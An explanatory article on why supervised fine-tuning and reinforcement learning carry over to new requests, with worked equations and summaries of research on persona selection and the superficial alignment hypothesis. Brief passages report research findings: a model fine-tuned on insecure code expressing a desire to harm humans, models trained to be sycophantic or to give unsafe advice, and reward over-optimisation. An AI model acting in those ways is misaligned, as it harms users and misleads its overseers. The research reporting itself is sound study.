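# How supervised examples and reinforcement learning generalise to new user requests

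## What supervised examples and rewards each teach

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues a question like any other text instead of treating it as a request. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which may follow "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the question came from an exam paper.

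Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on a set of prompts, which are the texts the model must respond to, including any standing instructions. After release, users send the model requests that were not in that set. The training generalises if it carries over to these new requests, and whether it does may depend on the training method.

Most assistants are trained with both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to imitate answers that someone else has supplied. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes applying SFT and then RL to GPT-3 to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025),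 a textbook that its author still revises online, describes some 2026 recipes as a round of general SFT, then more SFT and heavy RL for separate specialist models, then a final stage that merges the specialists into one. Experiments that compare SFT with RL therefore separate two methods that developers normally combine.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate. People can write the answers, as about 40 contractors did for InstructGPT, or a stronger model can. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^*$ for the demonstrated answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated answers, averaged over the dataset $D$:

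$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x,\, y^*_{<t})\Big]$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and $y^*_{<t}$ stands for the demonstrated tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at 0.1 adds 2.3, so training mostly raises the probability of tokens the model would not have picked. Lambert notes that this is the same loss as in the original text-prediction training. The data differ, and developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users will ask.

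SFT gives a dense signal because it corrects the model on every token of the answer, but the signal is also narrow. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoFT* that a demonstration is only one of many valid continuations. Another writer would have used different wording, reasoning steps or a different stopping point. Yet at each position, the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the one token in the data. Standard SFT also gives developers no way to mark an answer as bad, because it trains the model to imitate everything in the dataset.

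### Learning from rewards

In RL, the model samples its own complete answers, called rollouts, and each one receives a score, called the reward. For arithmetic or computer code, an automatic check can award 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. No such check exists for "write a short story about a bear", so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on every pair of answers in each ranking.

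The usual objective, which training maximises, is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally the model before RL. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference. It is the average, over answers sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. An answer whose probability has doubled contributes $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a model finds answers that the reward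 model scores highly but people would not. The penalty is optional, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran their RL experiments in *RL's Razor* without it.

The formulas also differ in where $y$ comes from. In the SFT loss, $y$ comes from the dataset and was usually written by a person or another model, so it is off-policy data. In the RL objective, the model being trained generates $y$, so the data is on-policy and changes as the model changes.

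A raw reward is hard to learn from by itself. Scoring 1 on an easy prompt is routine, and on a hard prompt it is news. An older algorithm, PPO, dealt with this by training another large network to estimate how well the model should expect to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a comparison among rollouts, under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and each answer's reward becomes an advantage, its standing relative to the group:

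$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, and each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 while each wrong one gets about −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer gets about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, with a cap on how much any single update can gain by changing a token's probability. In the basic version, every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem.

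The comparison only works if the rollouts' rewards differ. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes a common failure in which all eight rollouts on a hard question are wrong, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

### One prompt, three answers

Supervised examples and rewards can affect the same correct answer differently. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the model gives them probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. B and C are both correct, but the dataset's only demonstration for this prompt shows C. The network computes the probabilities from three raw scores, called logits, by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

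*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the SFT update to each logit is proportional to the target minus the current probability, where the target is 1 for C and 0 for the rest. For RL, we use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and leave out the KL penalty because it is zero at the start. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected update to a logit as the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average reward is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so the expected update to B's logit is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40) = +0.18.

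| | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct, demonstrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| SFT update to the logit | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Expected RL update to the logit | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| Probability after one SFT step of this size | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Probability after one RL step of this size | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

SFT pushes B down because nothing in the loss marks B as correct. The demonstrated answer is C, and SFT lowers every other answer in proportion to its current probability, whether or not it is right. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as equivalent to RL with an unusual reward. The demonstrated answer gets the reciprocal of its current probability, and every other answer gets zero. In the example, C would get 1/0.10 = 10 and B would get nothing. The average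 reward is then 1, and the RL formula gives −0.60, −0.30 and +0.90, the same as the SFT update. Under a reward that checks correctness, B scores above average, so its probability rises.

The figures −0.30 and +0.18 are pushes on logits, and probabilities can behave a little differently. If the SFT steps are very small, B's probability creeps up at first, because A's logit is falling twice as fast. Repeated training on C still drives B towards zero. RL ends with nearly all the probability on B and C together, most of it on B, where the model already leaned. (The two end points also lie at different KL distances from the starting model, which bears on how much else the model loses.)

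After one step in the table, the chance of a correct answer is higher under SFT (0.59) than under RL (0.50), and SFT has tripled the probability of C while RL has barely moved it. RL learns from what the model already writes, and C fails to appear in 43% of groups of eight rollouts, so in those groups its logit gets no push. If C were the only correct answer and started at a probability of one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no success to learn from, while a demonstration would immediately raise its logit by 0.999. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, RL without a warm start from good demonstrations often stalls on hard problems where SFT does well.

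The treatment of B also depends more on the data than on the loss. If half the demonstrations for this prompt showed B and half showed C, the SFT update would be −0.60 for A, +0.20 for B and +0.40 for C, so both correct answers would gain. Most datasets do not include more than one correct answer per prompt. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that when experimenters give both methods the same prompts, RL may train on eight rollouts per prompt while SFT trains on a single correct answer. Such a comparison varies the amount of data as well as the method.

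### Requests outside the training set

The example treats three logits as numbers that can be adjusted independently. In a real network, the same weights produce the logits for every prompt, so an update for one prompt also shifts the answers to others, including prompts that are not in the data. Both formulas above average over the finite set $D$, so neither has a term for prompts outside it.

The set of training prompts is also often small. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT and 31,000 for RL. Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million SFT examples but, by Lambert's account, only some 10,000 prompts in its final RL stage. At the extreme, *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) trains models by SFT and by RL on the same 64 programming problems to compare how far the learning generalises. Like SFT, RL has to generalise from a fixed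 list of prompts, though sampling many answers to each prompt can make the dataset look larger than it is. DeepSeekMath, for example, sampled 64 answers to each of roughly 144,000 questions, so one pass would yield about nine million answers to the same 144,000 questions.

How hard it is to generalise to a new request depends on how the request differs from the training data. The easiest case is a new request from the same source. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so the test prompts came from people whose prompts were not used in training but who used the same service for similar purposes. Success on these prompts shows that the model has done more than memorise its training prompts, but it shows little about how the model handles other kinds of request.

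With a changed instruction, the task stays the same but the prompt states it in different terms. Lin and colleagues use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In training, the moves are always "up", "down", "left" and "right", but in a test prompt 1 might mean up and 2 might mean down. In their card game, where the player combines four numbers to reach 24, the jack, queen and king count as 10 throughout training and as 5 or 7 in the test. A model that can still solve the puzzle can fail such a test by writing "up" when the prompt requires "1".

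A new task or subject requires a model to extend the skill it learned in training. Hou and colleagues train on mathematics problems and test on science, planning and multilingual reasoning. Lin and colleagues' harder puzzles are a similar case. Training uses a six-by-six Sokoban grid with one box, and the hardest test uses a ten-by-ten grid with two. The rules are the same, but a plan that worked in the small grid may be far too short for the large one.

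In a new setting, a model that has learned from single questions and answers may have to use tools. It might search, run a command, read the result and decide what to do next, so its early choices determine what it sees later. These settings also differ from one another. For example, Jing and colleagues train a model on customer-service work for retailers and airlines, among other tasks, and test it on telecoms and banking.

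Researchers call a test out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training prompts in some stated way, and the label is nearly useless unless readers know what the difference is. *DeepSeekMath* counts every benchmark as out-of-domain except the two that supplied its RL questions, although several of the others are also mathematics tests, some in Chinese. Hou and colleagues use similar language for a move from mathematics to planning. A claim that one method "generalises" and another does not may therefore hold for changed instructions but not for new subjects.

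### Gaining an ability and keeping the others

Further training can also make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting. Testing only the new skill will not reveal this loss, so Shenfeld and colleagues score each trained model both on held-out questions from the new task and on unrelated benchmarks of older abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. Two methods that score equally on the new task can differ widely on the older abilities.

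OpenAI ran into this problem early. After RL, its InstructGPT models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced it by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the RL updates.

A model's score on an untrained subject reflects both what carried over from training and what the model lost. Comparing it with the score before training can help separate the two. If the score rose, something carried over. If it fell, training did damage, which is worse than failing to generalise. An unchanged score is ambiguous, because a gain and a loss can cancel out.

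Jing and colleagues found that a single training run can raise some scores and lower others. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, by SFT on 36,000 demonstrations divided equally among mathematics, code, science and general reasoning, and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The science score rose from 82.7% to 87.1%, but the score on a mathematics test close to the training data fell from 52.0% to 42.3%. A smaller model given the same data improved on both tests, so SFT does not always cause this loss. In the customer-service runs, which used another model, SFT raised the share of solved tasks in telecoms and banking from 20.7% to 32.0% and lowered it in retail and airlines, the businesses it had trained on, from 48.3% to 35.0%. The retail and airline result is based on only 60 tasks, so the fall amounts to eight tasks. The score on a separate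 test of tool calling fell from 40.2% to 21.1% over about 5,000 cases, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

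## Why a few examples can change answers to many requests

Two main arguments suggest that training on a limited set of demonstrations will carry over to new requests. The first is statistical and covers new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. The second is that the base model already contains a way of answering requests, so fine-tuning only has to select it. If the second argument is right, training can also change answers to prompts from well outside that source. Most of the dispute is about how much this second argument explains.

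### New prompts from the same source

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a score on a task as an average over a probability distribution of prompts, which they estimate from a finite test set. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off such an estimate is likely to be. Suppose a model fails on a share $\hat e$ of $n$ prompts drawn independently from one source, and its true failure rate on that source is $e$. For any margin $\varepsilon$,

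$$P\big(|\hat e - e| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

With 1,000 prompts, the chance of being off by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%.

That bound is for prompts held out of training. Low error on the training prompts is weaker evidence, because training chose the weights to fit those very prompts. If training could have ended in any of $K$ models, a bound that covers all of them at once holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

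$$e \le \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with 7 billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that, for 1,000 training prompts, the square-root term in the bound is about 6,200. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. Counting every possible network therefore cannot explain why 1,000 demonstrations would be enough. A better explanation has to use the fact that fine-tuning starts from a base model and does not try all the possible settings.

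Even a tight bound limits only the overall failure rate on requests from the source. If one prompt in a thousand asks for legal advice, failing on all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to the model's overall failure rate. If the source contains no legal questions, the bound does not apply to them. Nor does it apply to schoolchildren's requests if the model was trained on requests from office workers.

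### Selecting a way of answering

Because a base model's training text comes from many different writers, the model predicts the next words better if it can pick up what kind of writer produced the text so far. After the same question, one writer might start a forum quarrel and another might give the answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a base model as a mixture over hidden states of the author. Write $z$ for a way of continuing text:

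$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that a writer of kind $z$ would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the weight the model gives that kind of writer. On this view, the base model can already reply like a helpful assistant, but it gives that kind of writer a low weight.

Fine-tuning then acts like evidence about who is answering. Call the assistant-like way $a$, lump all the others together as $o$, and give $a$ the same starting weight on every prompt. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by one factor for each example in the dataset $D$:

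$$\frac{p(a \mid D)}{p(o \mid D)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(o)} \prod_i \frac{p(y_i \mid x_i, a)}{p(y_i \mid x_i, o)}$$

Suppose $a$ starts with a weight of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each demonstrated answer is ten times as likely under $a$ as under $o$. One example then raises the weight of $a$ to 9%, two to 50%, three to 91% and four to 99%. To produce that factor of ten over an answer of 100 tokens, $a$ needs to give each token only about 1.023 times the probability that $o$ gives it.

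Examples can change answers to requests that don't resemble them. If the examples are all about cooking, the higher weight on $a$ still applies to a question about tax, because pretraining has already supplied $p(y \mid x, a)$ for tax questions. This requires a single way of answering that covers both subjects; if the base model had a separate one for each, the cooking examples would not change its answers about tax.

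*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI assistants in general. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that training on a prompt and answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer to that prompt. Some of the evidence comes from strange side effects of training. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can lead it to express a desire to harm humans. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In both cases, a person who did the first thing would be more likely to do the second.

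It is easier to find a character who explains a result afterwards than to predict the result, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

### What the examples cannot settle

Suppose two ways of behaving, $a$ and $b$, give every answer in the dataset the same probability. Every factor in the product is then 1, and the odds between them stay where they started:

$$\frac{p(a \mid D)}{p(b \mid D)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

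If the 1% in the earlier example is split into 0.9% for $a$ and 0.1% for $b$, then four examples, each ten times more likely under either of them than under anything else, raise $a$ to 89% and $b$ to 10%. A million more examples of the same kind would leave them at 90% and 10%. The examples nearly eliminate the alternatives that fit them less well, but the ratio between $a$ and $b$ still comes entirely from pretraining. The same happens when all the demonstrations carry one fixed instruction, or when chat examples fit an assistant that behaves well only in chat just as well as one that also behaves well with tools.

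A single example on which $a$ and $b$ differ can change the odds between them, which the million examples could not. If $a$ gives the demonstrated answer with probability 0.5 and $b$ gives it with probability 0.005, the odds in favour of $a$ rise from 9:1 to 900:1.

Changing the prompt can also change what an answer is evidence for. Suppose a malicious assistant would write the insecure code half the time and a careful one only once in a hundred. Each example then favours the malicious assistant by 50 to 1. If the prompt openly asks for insecure code, both assistants might write it half the time, and the example no longer favours either. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on the same code with such prompts did not become broadly misaligned. These experiments support the selection account better than the bird names do, because the prompts changed what the answers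 were evidence for without changing the answers themselves.

### Where Bayes' rule stops describing training

The mixture models the behaviour of a trained network but does not describe gradient descent, the procedure that lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps. For instance, Bayes' rule counts each demonstration once, whereas developers often train on the same demonstrations several times, changing the weights on every pass. The mixture also doesn't account for which weights the training is allowed to change.

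Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five open models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe answers about that subject and others. They converted the rates to probits, a scale based on the bell curve on which 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When training could change every layer of the network, plotting the rate for the training subject against the rate for another subject gave points close to a straight line for each pair of subjects. The line was mostly the same for all five models, and changing the learning rate or the length of training largely moved a model along its line.

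Restricting training to three neighbouring layers changed the slope. The slope from medicine to do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 for the three layers nearest the input and 0.37 for the three nearest the output. Suppose the same examples raise the rate of unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84% in both cases, and the rate for do-it-yourself advice starts at 10%. That rate would rise to about 26% with the steeper slope and 18% with the shallower one.

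Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic, meaning too flattering or agreeable. Sycophancy in new subjects rose about as much as it did in the training subject, whether training changed early layers or late ones. In terms of the mixture, sycophancy looks like a way of answering that spans subjects, while unsafe advice is partly tied to the subject in which the model learned it. For a model left out of the fit, the fitted lines typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy outside the training subject, compared with 67% of the variation in unsafe answers.

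Comparisons of networks before and after SFT give the selection account some indirect support. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of base models and their fine-tuned versions. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family, the similarity score (where 1 means the same structure) stayed above 0.98 through most of the layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. SFT seems to leave most of the base model's internal structure intact. But the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the middle layers, accuracy on school mathematics reached 37.5%, compared with 28% when they applied a similar kind of update to all the layers.

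### Training on answers alone

If fine-tuning mostly selects a way of answering, it should still work without much of what the demonstrations appear to teach. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from 1,030 demonstrations and trained on the answers alone, so the data no longer showed which answer belonged to which request.

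They then compared the model trained on answers alone with the same base model after ordinary SFT on the full demonstrations. A judge model picked the better answer to each test instruction, with a correction for length, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, won 43.3% of these comparisons after training on answers alone, up from 2.4% before any fine-tuning.

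Llama-2 may have already learned to follow instructions from examples with answers in its pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. The tuned model scored 43.7%, compared with 4.7% for the base model. Internet text still contains many questions followed by answers, and the selection account relies on that. Hewitt and colleagues also checked whether the answers restated the instructions. Slightly under 10% began by doing so, and removing those openings with an approximate method made almost no difference.

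A further test suggests why training on answers alone works. In 80.4% of cases, the Llama-2 base model assigned a higher probability to the proper answer to an instruction than to the answer to a different one, compared with 77.4% after SFT. The base model could already match answers to requests about as well as the trained one, but both answers could be very improbable next to other kinds of text. Training on answers alone addresses this by raising the probability of answers in general.

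Hewitt and colleagues went on to train on full demonstrations of a single narrow task. The table gives win rates against ordinary SFT.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
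| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model fine-tuned only on poems gave a general answer in prose when asked how US states got their names. A possible reason comes from viewing the pretrained model as a mixture of writers. A writer who follows the prompt and a writer who always produces a poem fit the poetry data equally well, so the result depends on how much weight each had before fine-tuning. The writer who follows the prompt had more, because few people in the pretraining text answer questions about state names in verse.

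Training on chess games had the opposite result: the models responded to almost everything with a chess game. This may be because the prompts in that dataset were the players' ratings and the answers were lists of moves, so the examples contained little that looked like a person replying to a request. Hewitt and colleagues instead suspect that the models learned this because chess openings are very predictable, with nearly all games beginning with one of a few moves. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

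The model trained on school mathematics also mixed its usual writing style with that of the dataset. It used the dataset's style for questions very similar to those in the dataset and answered most others normally, but it often ended those normal answers with four hash marks and a number, as every solution in the mathematics data does.

To see how simple the change from base model to assistant could be, Hewitt and colleagues wrote one by hand. They multiplied the base model's token probabilities by those of a small rule-based model and rescaled the product:

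$$p_{\text{new}}(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

Here $w$ is the next token and $x$ is the text so far. The first rule makes the answer more likely to end as it grows longer, the second penalises tokens that have already appeared, and the third changes the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. For example, the third rule makes "I" and "should" less likely because base models tended to use them in mistaken refusals. With these three rules and no further training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons. Removing any one rule lowered its win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

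None of the rules specifies which answer suits which instruction, so that knowledge must come from the base model. The answers were of modest quality, though. Ordinary SFT still won about three in four comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample answers they print really good.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The claim that fine-tuning selects from what pretraining taught is best known as the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, training a model to deal with users) teaches it which formats to use. If so, a fairly small set of demonstrations should be enough to align a model.

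To test this, researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, with no RL. Most came from question-and-answer sites and other online communities, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. People then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with the leading systems of April 2023 on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL, the figure was 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 demonstrations that another model had generated.

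Some of this is generalisation to new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. One group of researchers wrote training prompts and another wrote 230 of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the groups gave them some of the same ideas about what to ask. As a harder test, they graded 20 answers to prompts with no related example in the training data, such as a request for a stand-up routine. Nine were excellent, seven were acceptable and four failed. These results are similar to those on 50 ordinary test prompts, where half the answers were excellent and six failed, but 20 answers are too few to show more than that performance did not drop drastically.

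LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations contained no exchanges with more than one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues were probably too few to teach the model how conversation works.

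In the same study, training a smaller model on 16 times as many demonstrations from one website did not improve the ratings of its answers. In the mixture, once the assistant-like way of answering has 99% of the weight, more evidence for it can raise that weight by at most one percentage point.

### Objections from harder tasks

Preference ratings can depend on an answer's style as much as its content, and the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a few examples can set the style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with right and wrong answers. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5%. Yet a judge model chose the LIMA copy's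 answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

This is a problem for any evidence based on a judge's preferences, including the win rates from training on answers alone. Those win rates are good evidence that a model replies like an assistant, but much weaker evidence that its replies are correct.

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of examples. Formatting errors fell little after the first 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so it was still improving where one might expect it to level off under the hypothesis.

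A defender could reply that the later examples make a finer selection, say of a careful problem solver over a careless one. The mixture does have a ceiling, however. Reweighting cannot make an answer likelier than it is under the most favourable way of answering that the base model contains:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \le \max_z\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Fine-tuning can add knowledge that a model did not get from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 news events that happened after its pretraining ended. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on direct questions about the events, and from 12% to 37% on questions that required combining an event with another fact. A copy that had first been trained on multi-step questions about older facts reached 55% on the combined questions after the same fine-tuning on the news events, so earlier fine-tuning can make new knowledge more usable.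 *LIMA* claimed that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which leaves room for some of this.

Lambert's textbook accepts a version of the selection view, which it calls "elicitation". Its example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers changed little except the training after pretraining. But Lambert calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because a base model trained by RL on mathematics problems can learn to write long chains of thought (intermediate reasoning before the final answer) and then score higher on many reasoning tests. RL took only about 5% as much computing time as pretraining for DeepSeek R1, an influential reasoning model, but its share has been growing, and Lambert expects elicitation to remain a good description only of lighter training. This argument from scale is reasonable, but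 a long training run could still be bringing out something the base model could already do.

Models may also have achieved some early successes without making much use of the instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) studied models trained on hundreds of language tasks, each with a written definition, and tested on new ones. They cut the definition down to the list of labels for tasks with a fixed set of labels, and removed it altogether for tasks with free-text answers. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models given the full definitions.

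They then worked out how much a model could gain from format alone. With one training example per task, the share of answers that were valid labels rose from 27% to 97%, and accuracy on the labelling tasks rose from 13% to 43%. Picking a label at random scored 42.6%, so the 30-point rise in accuracy does not by itself show that the model had learned to follow new instructions.

With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the models learned more than format. The main experiments used a model with only 770 million parameters, which may not have had a competent way of doing the new tasks that training could select. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 more varied instructions. Its score on free-text tasks fell from 44.4 to 34.8 when they removed the definitions, so Alpaca was using them.

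### How much information fine-tuning adds

Supporters and critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis were partly arguing about undefined words, since "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" can each cover a lot. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a length. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $s$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level when it can use the model:

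$$C(T_s \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge s\}$$

$P_\theta$ is the program $P$ with access to the weights. Under the hypothesis, a pretrained model lets a short program do many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs. A program could contain a prompt with a few examples, a compressed set of training demonstrations or a small set of changes to the weights. Without adaptation, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%.

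These results are compatible with the critics' findings. Reaching a good score may take very little added information, while reaching the best possible score takes a great deal. Before SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, went through its developers' fine-tuning and RL, its performance on mathematics levelled off only with programs of about 6 gigabytes. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference, so this training had made the ability much easier to reach. The developers had included practice problems from the same mathematics dataset, which may account for part of the effect.

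The restatement is also weaker than the original claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not set a length below which adaptation counts as superficial. In the four-example calculation, raising the probability of the assistant-like way of writing from 1% to 99% took about 13 bits of evidence. The 151-kilobyte program has about 1.2 million bits, far more than are needed to pick an assistant out of a hundred kinds of writer. A program's length also does not include the data or computing time used to find it, so even a short program can be hard to find. The results therefore do not show that a few demonstrations would be enough.

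Short programs make the statistical argument more useful. There are fewer than $2^{4359}$ programs of up to 4,358 bits. If training chose among these programs instead of all possible settings of the weights, and had 100,000 problems, the square root in the bound would be about 0.12 (with $\delta$ at 5%). The failure rate on new problems would then probably be at most 12 percentage points above the rate in training. This holds only if the new problems come from the same source as the training problems and the base model had not already seen the training problems.

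## Why examples need varied instructions

If every demonstration has the same instruction, a model that ignores the instruction can give the same answers as one that uses it, so the examples can't distinguish between them. Varying the instructions solves this, provided that the right answer changes with the instruction. Researchers were already doing this before ChatGPT by training one model on many tasks at once.

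### Many tasks in one training set

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on 62 existing language datasets. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test the model on one type of task, they left that whole cluster out of training. The resulting model, FLAN, outscored the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt.

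Scores on new types of task generally rose as Wei and colleagues added training clusters, and were still rising at seven, the most they tried. Instructions also helped. Averaged over four held-out clusters, FLAN scored 55.2, while a version trained and tested with only the task and dataset names scored 47.0. Kung and Peng found that removing task definitions lowered scores much less, but their main model was less than a hundredth of FLAN's size.

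Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved FLAN's scores by almost 10%, but rewording the instructions, with ten templates per dataset instead of one, made very little difference. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a better result from rewording in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They trained their model, T0, on prompts from 36 contributors, whom they had encouraged to be creative. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that reversed the task, such as by asking for a question to fit a given answer, raised the median again on 9 of the 11.

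*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* describes the largest of these early collections, 1,616 tasks with written definitions. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained models on up to 757 of the tasks and tested them on 119 others, scoring each answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. The score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled. Using more than 64 examples per task did not help. A model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as a larger, 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks (48.4).

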